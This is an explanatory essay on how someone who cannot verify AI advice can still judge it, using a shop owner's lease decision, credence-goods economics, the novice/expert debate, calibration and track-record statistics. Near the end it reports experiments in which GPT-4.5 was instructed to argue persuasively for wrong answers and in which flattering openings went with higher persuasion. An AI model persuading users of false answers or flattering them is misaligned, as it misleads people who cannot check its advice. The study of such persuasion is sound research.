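# How to judge AI advice that cannot be checked before acting on it

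## The problem of advice that cannot be checked first

People mostly take advice on matters they cannot judge for themselves, since anyone who could tell a good answer from a bad one would hardly need to ask. A patient asks a doctor about a drug, a driver asks a mechanic about a noise, and many people now ask AI systems such questions. Philosophers call the difficulty of judging such advice the novice/expert problem, and economists study a closely related problem in the markets for repairs and medical treatment. A novice, in this sense, is someone who cannot use their own opinions in a field to judge an answer in it. The adviser is the person or AI system whose answer the novice has to judge.

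A novice may still have grounds for trusting an adviser. Outcome-based trust rests on earlier advice that turned out well. Reputational trust rests on other people or bodies vouching for the adviser. Expertise-based trust rests on signs of competence, such as credentials, arguments or stated confidence.

### A five-year lease

Suppose a woman runs a shoe shop on a lease that her landlord renews each year. He now offers her five years at a fixed £40,000 a year, £200,000 in all, and wants an answer by Friday. She has never negotiated a commercial lease, and a solicitor would cost more than she wants to spend. So she pastes the draft lease into an AI system, adds her accounts and asks whether to sign.

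The answer is yes, with a stated confidence of 80 per cent and four reasons. The rent is a tenth of her yearly sales of £400,000. The repairs clause is normal for a shop of this size. Rents on her street will probably rise by more than 10 per cent over the next three years. Five fixed years will leave her better off than carrying on year by year.

She can check the first reason with a calculator before Friday. She can read the clause on repairs, but she doesn't know what is normal. The rent forecast can't be checked for three years, which is too late to help her decide. She may never find out whether five fixed years beat yearly renewals, because she will live through only one of the two. Even if she signs and the shop does well, it might have done just as well on the old terms.

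### When the user finds out

Economists sort goods and services by how the buyer learns about their quality, and the same categories apply to advice. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third class, the credence good, whose quality the buyer can hardly judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example.

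An AI system can supply all of these in one afternoon. If the shop owner asks for a politer version of her letter to the landlord, she gets something like a search good, because she can judge the letter by reading it before she sends it. Instructions for reconnecting her card terminal are an experience good, because she will know within five minutes of trying them whether they work. The recommendation to sign is a credence good. The rent forecast falls between the last two, because experience will show whether it was right, but only after she has paid three years' rent.

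Credence goods are hard to judge because a successful result doesn't show the buyer whether she needed everything she bought. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic does too little, the car still won't run and the customer notices. If he replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and she can't tell that she paid for far more than she needed. Overly cautious advice can similarly go unnoticed. If the AI system had told the shop owner not to sign, and the next five years had passed quietly, she couldn't have known what she gave up by not signing.

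There is some evidence that this ignorance does harm. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That fits the idea that surgeons operate more readily on people who cannot question the need for it, although doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery. They also mention a US Department of Transportation survey in which more than half of car repairs were classed as unnecessary.

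The analogy with AI advice is limited because in most of this literature the seller knows what the buyer needs, and the worry is that he will cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly set aside the possibility that some experts diagnose better than others. Sellers in their model stay honest under a few conditions, one of which is that customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the seller liable when a cheap one fails. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, use a different model and find that some fraud always persists. With an AI system, error is at least as pressing a worry as fraud, and a rule that made cheating unprofitable would not prevent honest mistakes. The analogy still holds for the buyer, who cannot assess the service beforehand and often cannot afterwards either.

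The problem also depends on how much the buyer knows. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary, which removes much of the problem for that patient. Similarly, a property lawyer who asked the AI system about the same draft could check the remark about repairs against her own knowledge. The rest of the difficulty arises because the shop owner cannot do this.

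### The novice/expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a man who only pretends to be one. The examiner would have to question the man about health and disease, the subjects a doctor knows, and then find out whether his statements were true and his treatments right. Socrates holds that nobody can do either without knowing medicine. So only a doctor can expose a false doctor, and a patient without medical knowledge cannot make the check.

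Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, accepts most of this but still thinks the patient can be rational. His layperson has not done the research behind the expert's view, could not do it, cannot assess its merits and may not even understand it, but can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig's main argument is that denying this leads to an absurd conclusion. People in any complex culture believe a great deal that they could never verify for themselves, and if all of those beliefs were irrational, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

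This view requires a large amount of deference. Hardwig thinks a layperson who asks the right questions can catch a few quacks, but only the obvious ones. She can ask her own doctor which cardiologist is good, but then she is relying on another expert as well. She may raise objections, but the expert decides whether they are any good. Hardwig allows one important exception. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the matter or is covering for colleagues. In a later paper, published in 1991, he called this kind of trust "at least partially blind".

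Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to the word "blind" because it implies that a novice could never be justified in trusting one expert over another, and he thinks novices sometimes can be. He does grant the central difficulty. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with her own, but a novice either has no views on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them as a test.

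Checking an adviser's answers against hunches that are no better than chance doesn't help. Suppose the adviser is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions on leases, the shop owner's hunches are right half the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree and are both right in 40 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.5), and they agree and are both wrong in 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5). So when they agree, the adviser is right 40 times out of 50, which is still 80 per cent. If she follows the adviser only when the answer matches her hunch, she is just following her hunch, and will be right half the time.

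People still seem to judge advice they cannot check. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's recommendations with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess what others tell them. Much of what people do matches the recommendations. They look at past performance, what the majority thinks and whether a source has reason to take care, but they also accept a message more readily when it fits what they already believe. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo fairly complain that the philosophical debate has assumed competent and unbiased novices. They add that nobody yet has a systematic account of how real novices choose which experts to trust, so Goldman's proposals are better read as advice to novices than as a description of what they do.

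Goldman responds with the example of a juror who has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime and has no opinion about who committed it, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Similarly, a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may have separate reasons for believing that the expert's reasons are good. Hardwig's formula already allows for such second-hand reasons, so the two philosophers are closer than the word "blind" suggests. They differ over how much a novice can do with these reasons. In Hardwig's account, a layperson mostly finds someone better informed and defers, while Goldman thinks she can sometimes tell which of two rivals deserves more belief, though he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

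### What a novice can check

Goldman distinguishes esoteric from exoteric statements, and part of what a novice can do depends on the difference. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements are ones the novice can judge. In the lease answer, the ratio of rent to sales is exoteric for the shop owner and the remark about repairs is esoteric. The classification depends on the person and the time, so an esoteric statement can become exoteric. This happens to the prediction of an eclipse on the day the eclipse is due, and it will happen to the forecast about rents in three years.

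A statement can be esoteric because the novice does not understand it, or because she understands it but still cannot judge it. Goldman makes this distinction in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for AI systems, which can put almost any jargon into plain words on request. If the draft describes the lease as "full repairing and insuring", the shop owner can ask what that means and learn that she would pay for repairs and insurance. She then understands the sentence, but she is no better able to tell whether the explanation is correct or whether such terms are normal for a shop like hers. She could easily mistake understanding the advice for being able to judge it.

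Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts, and he does not claim the list is complete. These sources fit the three kinds of trust roughly as follows.

| Source of evidence | Kind of trust | In the lease case |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's arguments, and how they fare against a rival's | Expertise-based | The four reasons for signing |
| Agreement of other experts | Closest to reputational | A solicitor who also recommends signing |
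| Appraisals by people who know the field, including credentials | Reputational for appraisals, expertise-based for credentials | A law society's published test of AI systems on leases |
| Interests and biases | A reason to discount any of the three | A payment from letting agents to the company behind the system |
| Track record | Outcome-based | How the system's earlier advice on leases turned out |

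Credentials and agreement fit only loosely. An adviser can display credentials as signs of competence, but their value as evidence comes from the body that awarded them, so Goldman classes them as appraisals. Agreement fits even less well, because a solicitor who recommends signing is talking about the lease and may never have heard of the AI system. The value of that agreement depends on whether the solicitor reached the view independently. Goldman thinks the track record may be the novice's best source of the five, though he admits that novices only occasionally have access to one.

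### Reliability, calibration and the likelihood ratio

Goldman's novice wants to know which of two experts to believe, whereas the shop owner has only one adviser and £200,000 at stake. Learning that this AI system is better than another would not help her much if both are poor, so she needs some idea of how good the advice is in absolute terms.

The basic measure is reliability, the share of an adviser's answers that are right on a stated kind of question. An adviser who correctly answers 90 out of 100 questions about the meaning of lease clauses is 90 per cent reliable on such questions. Reliability differs from a reputation for being right, which, as Grundmann notes in *Experts*, charlatans can have and unrecognised geniuses lack. Reliability is also not enough to make someone an expert. Grundmann gives the example of a person who suspends judgment on almost everything. Nearly all of that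 person's few beliefs may be true, yet nobody would call them an expert. Similarly, an AI system that declined every hard question about leases could be highly reliable on the rest but of little use to someone who needed a hard one answered. Grundmann also imagines a man who knows no mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a famous mathematician. The man is highly reliable but, Grundmann argues, not an expert. That may not matter to someone who only wants a correct answer, and she can leave open whether an AI system could count as an expert.

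Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If an adviser claims to be 80 per cent sure of each of 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the adviser is well calibrated at that level; if only 30 are right, the adviser is overconfident. Calibration is different from reliability, which is how often the adviser is right. An adviser who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always claims 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the advice is useless. If an adviser is right nine times in ten but never claims more than 60 per cent confidence, the advice is reliable but the adviser is underconfident.

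The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that an adviser recommends signing in 80 per cent of the cases where signing is the better choice and in 20 per cent of the cases where it is the worse one. The ratio is then 80/20, or 4. To use it, the shop owner multiplies the odds she would have given beforehand by the ratio:

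odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

If she thought signing was as likely to be right as wrong, odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If she had good reason to think only one such lease in five is worth signing, the same advice from the same adviser should turn odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. This calculation treats an expert's opinion as evidence about the matter itself, as Goldman does when he asks what a second expert's agreement adds. If an expert is more likely to hold a view when it is true than when it is false, the fact that the expert holds it seems to be evidence for it, though Hardwig denied that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for what the expert believes.

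The likelihood ratio also shows when an adviser's reliability makes the advice look more useful than it is. In a town where nine leases in ten are worth signing, an adviser who tells everybody to sign has a reliability of 90 per cent. But the likelihood ratio is 1, because the adviser says the same thing whether the lease is good or bad, so a shop owner who hears the advice learns nothing about her own lease.

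Even an adviser with a high reliability and a high ratio can be wrong about this lease. If ten shop owners take similar questions to an adviser who is right nine times in ten, on average one of them will get a wrong answer, and its wording may not reveal the error. A poor adviser will also get some answers right. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, since signing may have been the better choice given everything anyone could have known, even if the shop then fails because the council closes the road for a year. A reliability figure also applies to one kind of question, while the lease answer involves several. The same AI system could be right 90 per cent of the time about what clauses mean and 60 per cent of the time about where rents are going, and the recommendation to sign depends on both.

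## Judging an adviser by its past results

The shop owner may be able to judge the advice she took last year because she has since seen what happened, even though she cannot judge the advice in front of her now. This is why Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. But he also points out that judging an adviser's old answers about leases seems to require knowledge of leases, which a novice lacks. It isn't clear why she could tell in October whether an answer was right if she couldn't tell in March.

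### The eclipse argument

Goldman replies with the example of a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Laypeople can't check the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it that day by looking up. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, people who could not have made them can infer that she has a way of predicting eclipses that they lack. They don't have to understand her method, so the argument could also apply to an AI system.

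The argument also covers repairs and medical treatment. Few people can say in advance what will fix a broken air conditioner, but anyone can tell afterwards whether it works. Goldman adds in passing that the novice should see the treated system recover faster than untreated ones do. This condition matters because most colds clear up within a week or two whatever the patient takes, so a useless cold remedy can have a nearly perfect record.

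People may not need to reason about advisers' records to benefit from them. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) simulated a community using 376 Americans' judgments of how probable each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was. Each simulated agent copied one person's answers, consulted other agents, and became more likely to return to any that had done better than it had. The agents increasingly deferred to the most accurate members, although none kept a record. But the program revealed the true answer after every round, and people who ask for advice about leases seldom learn the right answer.

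Outside a simulation, the eclipse argument works only if someone wrote the prediction down beforehand, because memory is a poor substitute. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes an earlier experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. The shop owner could make the same mistake about an AI system's forecast, especially a vague one. A forecast that rents will rise by more than 10 per cent in three years can turn out to be wrong, but she can remember a forecast that they "may well rise, depending on the economy" as a success whatever happens.

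The novice also has to be able to recognise the result, and waiting doesn't always make that possible. After three years the shop owner will know whether the rent forecast was right, but she will still need someone who knows about leases to tell her whether the repairs clause was normal.

Finally, the adviser has to succeed more often than guessing would. Goldman points out that many expert questions have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor who finds the right medicine among tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed it, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon did not find the right series of steps by chance. Yes-or-no questions are much easier to guess. Someone who answers ten of them by tossing a coin has about a 1 in 93 chance of getting at least nine right, so about eleven in a thousand coin-tossers will have a record that good. If the shop owner hears about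 an adviser only because of its good record, she should consider how many others started out and were never mentioned.

Even where records exist, a novice may be unable to see them. A juror in a civil trial, for example, cannot investigate the rival expert witnesses' past results. But Goldman thinks a few good records can support trust in many more people, because an expert with a good record can train others or vouch for them.

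### How much a short record shows

Suppose the shop owner has recorded ten answers from her AI system on similar questions, and nine turned out well. Ten results are too few to conclude that the system is 90 per cent reliable, because chance can strongly affect such a small sample.

One common way of allowing for this starts from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before any results come in. After *s* good results in *n* trials, the estimate is then

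estimated reliability = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Nine good results out of ten give an estimate of 10/12, or 83 per cent. The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter less as real results accumulate. On the same assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true reliability lies between roughly 59 and 98 per cent, so the system could be nearly perfect or wrong two times in five. With ninety good results in a hundred, the interval would narrow from about 39 percentage points to about 12.

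A perfect record also proves less than people might expect. If an adviser fails at a rate *f*, the chance of *n* results without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *f* gives approximately

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

With 30 clean results, the bound is about 10 per cent. Bringing the bound below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean results, or nearly six years of asking one question a week. A single failure raises the number of results needed to about 470.

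A short record of good answers is least useful where failures are rare but serious. A parent might ask an AI system 30 questions about doses of children's medicine and get no bad answers. But a system that gave a dangerous dose one time in fifty would still answer all 30 questions correctly more than half the time. The parent has good evidence that the system isn't wrong one time in three, but very little evidence about whether it is safe enough to use without checking the packet.

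These figures are based on the assumptions that the questions are alike, that the adviser stays the same and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The estimate can change considerably depending on which earlier questions are counted as similar.

### When luck affects the result

So far a good result has meant that the advice was right. When the advice is about a decision, luck also affects the result. Good advice about stock can turn out badly because of a wet summer, for example, so each result is weaker evidence about the adviser.

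The likelihood ratio measures how much a good result should raise confidence in an adviser. If good advice turns out well 80 per cent of the time and poor advice 60 per cent of the time, a good result is 80/60, or 1.33, times as probable when the advice is good. Each good result therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 1.33. If the shop owner starts with even odds, she needs eleven good results in a row before the odds reach 20 to 1. If the rates are 65 and 60 per cent, the ratio is only 1.08 and she needs 38 in a row.

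Even a good adviser would rarely manage such runs. If it gives good results 80 per cent of the time, the chance of eleven in a row is under 9 per cent. A realistic record includes failures, and each one counts against the adviser. The last column below gives the rough length of record needed for a good adviser that fails about as often as expected.

| How often good and poor advice turn out well | A good result multiplies the odds by | A bad result multiplies the odds by | Unbroken run needed for 20 to 1 | Typical mixed record needed for 20 to 1 |
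|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 1.33 | 0.50 | 11 | About 33 results |
| 65% and 60% | 1.08 | 0.88 | 38 | About 570 results |

The improvement of five percentage points in the second row is worth having for someone who makes many decisions. No individual is likely to detect it from her own experience, although a controlled trial with thousands of people could detect it.

### Outcome bias

People tend to infer far more than this from a single result. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome adds nothing to what the person judging already knows about the decision.

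Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the risk was the same in both versions. Over all the matched cases, a success raised the rating by 0.70.

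Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count in rating a decision. Seven said they should not, yet all seven had rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but they had also rated successes higher.

In another experiment, students judged a gamble by its result even though a fair roulette wheel decided it. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the cautious choice lower when they learned that the gamble would have paid off. These results make it much less plausible that students were being reasonable when they marked down a doctor whose patient died, perhaps because they thought the doctor had overlooked something.

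Twenty students is a small sample, but the main finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. The average ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision. The original experiment found differences of 0.21 to 0.53 on a related measure. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

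The experiment closest to taking advice tested whether people would let someone else decide for them. Baron and Hershey had 111 students imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix of colors. In two versions, the classmate chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate go on choosing and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

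The winning classmate had chosen worse. A red card from the mystery deck suggests that the deck contains many red cards, which is a reason to stay with it, while a black card is a reason to leave. Both classmates left, but the winner had drawn a red card and the loser a black one, so only the loser chose sensibly. The students rewarded luck when deciding whom to rely on next, which is when trust based on outcomes needs to be accurate.

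A novice should still take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey deliberately gave the students everything the decision-maker knew, so that the outcome would not be evidence about the quality of the decision. When the judge knows less than the decision-maker, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. This applies to a user who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning about leases. People can also learn from a series of similar decisions how probable each outcome is. The difficulty is giving an outcome the right weight. If a good adviser succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a poor one 60 per cent, a single result does not justify a change of heart. One good result should raise the shop owner's confidence that her adviser is good from 50 per cent to 57 per cent, and one bad result should lower it from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

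### When experience teaches

Long experience can give someone real skill, or just make them confident. Psychologists have studied the difference mainly in professionals. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed.

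Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only where the environment is regular enough to contain useful cues, and where they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses there could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock-picking and long-range political forecasting do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Some forecasters in such fields will be right by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that they are prone to mistake their luck for skill.

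Their conditions concern the expert, but similar ones apply to a user trying to learn how good an adviser is. The adviser's performance has to be regular enough for its earlier answers to be evidence about later ones, and the user has to find out which answers were right. She may be able to judge its directions for the card terminal well but its rent forecasts badly, because the forecasts give her only one result in three years.

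Misleading feedback can be worse than slow or missing feedback, which at least leaves a user aware that she doesn't know. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, which give people accurate feedback, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is absent or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a Learning Spy blog post, recounts his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist who knows how weather systems develop and soon finds out whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein repeat one of his examples of a wicked environment, in which an early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

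Advice can create the same trap on a smaller scale. If an AI system tells the shop owner that her new assistant is unreliable, she may cut his hours and check on him constantly until he stops trying. The warning will then look correct. If the system advises her against five excellent suppliers and she orders from none of them, she will have no trouble with them and may credit the advice. She could learn more by placing a small order with one of them, if she can afford to lose the money.

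Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as money owed to a firm but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A user who combines all of an adviser's answers into one record can easily miss such a difference.

### Keeping a log

Even a simple written log can help with several of these problems, but the user should fill in each entry before acting on the advice. The shop owner's log might look like this.

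| Question | Advice | Stated confidence | What she would have done otherwise | Date and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can she reconnect the card terminal? | Restart the router, then the terminal | 90% | Telephoned the supplier | Today: does a test payment go through? |
| Will the council approve her new shop sign? | Yes, so apply | 85% | Not applied | 12 May: the council's decision |
| Will at least 100 pairs of winter boots sell by the end of January? | Yes, so order 120 | 70% | Ordered 80 | 31 January: pairs sold, from the till |
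| Will rents on her street rise by more than 10% in three years? | Yes | None given | Assumed no change | Three years from now: asking rents for similar shops |
| Should she sign the five-year lease? | Yes | 80% | Renewed yearly | No clear test |

She should record the question and the advice in the exact words used, so that she cannot improve them later. The test should provide ground-truth feedback, which means learning from a source other than the adviser whether the advice was right. The council's letter and the till both provide this, but asking the AI system in January whether its forecast had been good would not.

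If the system states its confidence, she can check how well calibrated it is, but only after many results. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser that claims 80 per cent confidence will get six or fewer out of ten answers right about one time in eight, so a score of six would not show that the system was overconfident. If the system gives no figure, she can ask for one when she gets the advice, since a figure given after the outcome is no use for this check.

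The fourth column is probably the easiest to neglect. Without it, she can tell from the log that the advice was usually right, but not that asking was worth the trouble. Suppose she has logged 40 yes-or-no questions and wrote down her own answer before asking each one. The AI system agreed with her on 28 of them, so following it made no difference. On the other 12, it was right eight times and she was right four times. With a uniform prior, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate in such disagreements runs from about 39 to 86 per cent, so it may still be no better than she is.

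She should log the advice she rejects as well as the advice she follows, because she can often score both. Even if she never applied for a sign, the council's decision on a neighbour's similar one would give her some evidence about the advice. She should also include routine successes and minor failures, since a log of only memorable cases would be skewed in the same way as her memory. When something goes badly wrong, she should reread the entry and ask what anyone could have known on the day. Baron and Hershey recommend this kind of review for judging other people's decisions. A novice can do only part of it, because she may not know what a competent adviser would have noticed. But she can at least distinguish a road closure that nobody expected from a date in the lease that the system misread.

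Most of the advice she can score this way will be about small decisions with quick results, like the card terminal and the boots. The lease is a large decision that takes years to play out, and the recommendation to sign it has no clear test. Even if it had one, taking one five-year lease at a time would give her ten results in fifty years.

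## What users learn about an AI system from results, with and without feedback

A written log is useful only if its owner changes her mind in response to what it shows. Researchers have studied how people do this with AI systems, in experiments where participants see in about an hour the kind of results they would ordinarily see over months or years. Some experiments gave people the correct answer after each response, and others gave no feedback. Together they show how much people's trust in an AI system depends on finding out whether it was right.

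### Early work on outcome feedback

Much of the early research started from a worry that people trusted algorithms too little. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024, first posted in 2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues ran two nearly identical experiments with a total of 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw the prediction of a statistical model that was correct about 79 per cent of the time, and could revise their estimates. Some then learned what the couple had done.

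The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

The weight a person gives to AI advice is how far they move from their own estimate towards the AI's, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. If someone says 40 per cent, the AI predicts 60 and the person moves to 50, the weight is 0.5. Feedback raised the weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, more than explanations of the predictions did. Accuracy improved much less, with a modest gain in the first experiment and no clear gain in the second.

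This may be partly because feedback made people more extreme in both directions. The share of estimates that overshot the AI's prediction rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent. People who had followed a prediction that turned out worse than their own first guess relied on the AI less afterwards, although one bad prediction is weak evidence about a model that is right four times in five. Baron and Hershey's students similarly overreacted to single outcomes.

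Everyone in these experiments had the same AI adviser, so the results can't show whether people can tell a good adviser from a bad one.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing at random.

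Experiment 1 used 123 undergraduates. Each answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent, and then discussed five of them by text message with "an advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The students didn't know this, though their instructions warned them that the advisor might be wrong. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with 42 students, half the time with 44, and never with 37. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

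The student had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, of which two were right and two were wrong. The adviser agreed with two of these answers and disagreed with the other two, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question, which the student had felt very unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

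Jones and colleagues recorded whether the student finally chose the adviser's answer and how far the student's confidence moved towards it. An unsure student might switch answers anyway, so the researchers set a baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's confidence before the conversation. A student with 20 per cent confidence would switch by chance 40 per cent of the time. The average baseline for the fifth question was also 40 per cent.

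On that question, 95 per cent of students agreed with the always-right adviser, 80 per cent with the half-right one and 61 per cent with the always-wrong one. Their confidence moved towards the adviser's answer by 48, 30 and 19 points respectively. The always-right adviser clearly did better than the always-wrong one on both measures. The differences between the half-right adviser and the other two were less clear, as one would expect after only four results.

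The 61 per cent is not clear evidence of irrationality. With the uniform prior used earlier, four failures in four trials give an estimated reliability of 1/6, or 17 per cent, and a student who believed that should have ignored the adviser or even chosen the opposite answer. But a student who suspected that the adviser was a chatbot, and remembered chatbots being right 18 times out of 20, would still estimate its reliability at 18/24, or 75 per cent, after the four failures. This defence is limited, because the students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Many seem to have noticed that it was unreliable and followed it anyway.

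### The same conversations without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. This time, students agreed with the three advisers on the last question 90, 88 and 89 per cent of the time. Students who had heard four false arguments were as ready to accept the adviser's next answer as students who had heard four true ones.

Jones and colleagues had run the two earlier experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. In Experiment 3, they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also dropped the half-right adviser and made the last question much harder for the adviser to win. For that question, they chose the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer and the chance baseline fell to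 about 3 per cent. About half of the students saw only a static hint, a single line giving the AI's answer without reasons, instead of having a conversation.

The table shows how often the adviser won agreement on the last question in all four experiments.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
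| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: static hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: static hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The paper's abstract gives 48 per cent for the always-wrong adviser and 38 per cent for the other adviser without feedback, and 21 and 67 per cent with it. These figures come only from the conversations in Experiment 3 and are not averages over the four experiments. The always-wrong adviser's ten-point lead without feedback could be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advice. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser's figure was no longer clearly above the baseline.

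Static hints persuaded far fewer students, but the pattern was similar. A good record made the hints more persuasive when students received feedback and made no reliable difference when they did not. Students may therefore have simply learned whether the adviser's answers tended to be right, without building any special trust through conversation.

The students without feedback did notice some of the adviser's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48 per cent if it was arguing for something false. Yet resisting a false argument did not make them warier of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Such caution would have been reasonable,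 because students were wrong 45 per cent of the time even when they were at least 90 per cent confident, which made their disagreement with the adviser weak evidence against it.

In some earlier experiments, people did recognise poor advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice in the form of a year and a range. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still see that 1450 is absurd. Bad advice is harder to spot when there are only two possible answers, and a chatbot can produce a plausible argument for either. The shop owner would notice if the AI system put a fair rent for her shop at £400,000 a year, but she might not notice a false answer about whether a clause was normal.

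Without feedback, a student may be swayed by things that have little to do with accuracy. Across the experiments, the odds that the AI persuaded a student were about two and a half times as high when its first message included flattery, but flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause. Students who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects.

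### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and less so as the adviser proved reliable. Experiment 4 tested this with 386 adults recruited online. Of these, 263 received advice, all with feedback, and most of the rest played the adviser for someone else. The AI adviser was GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

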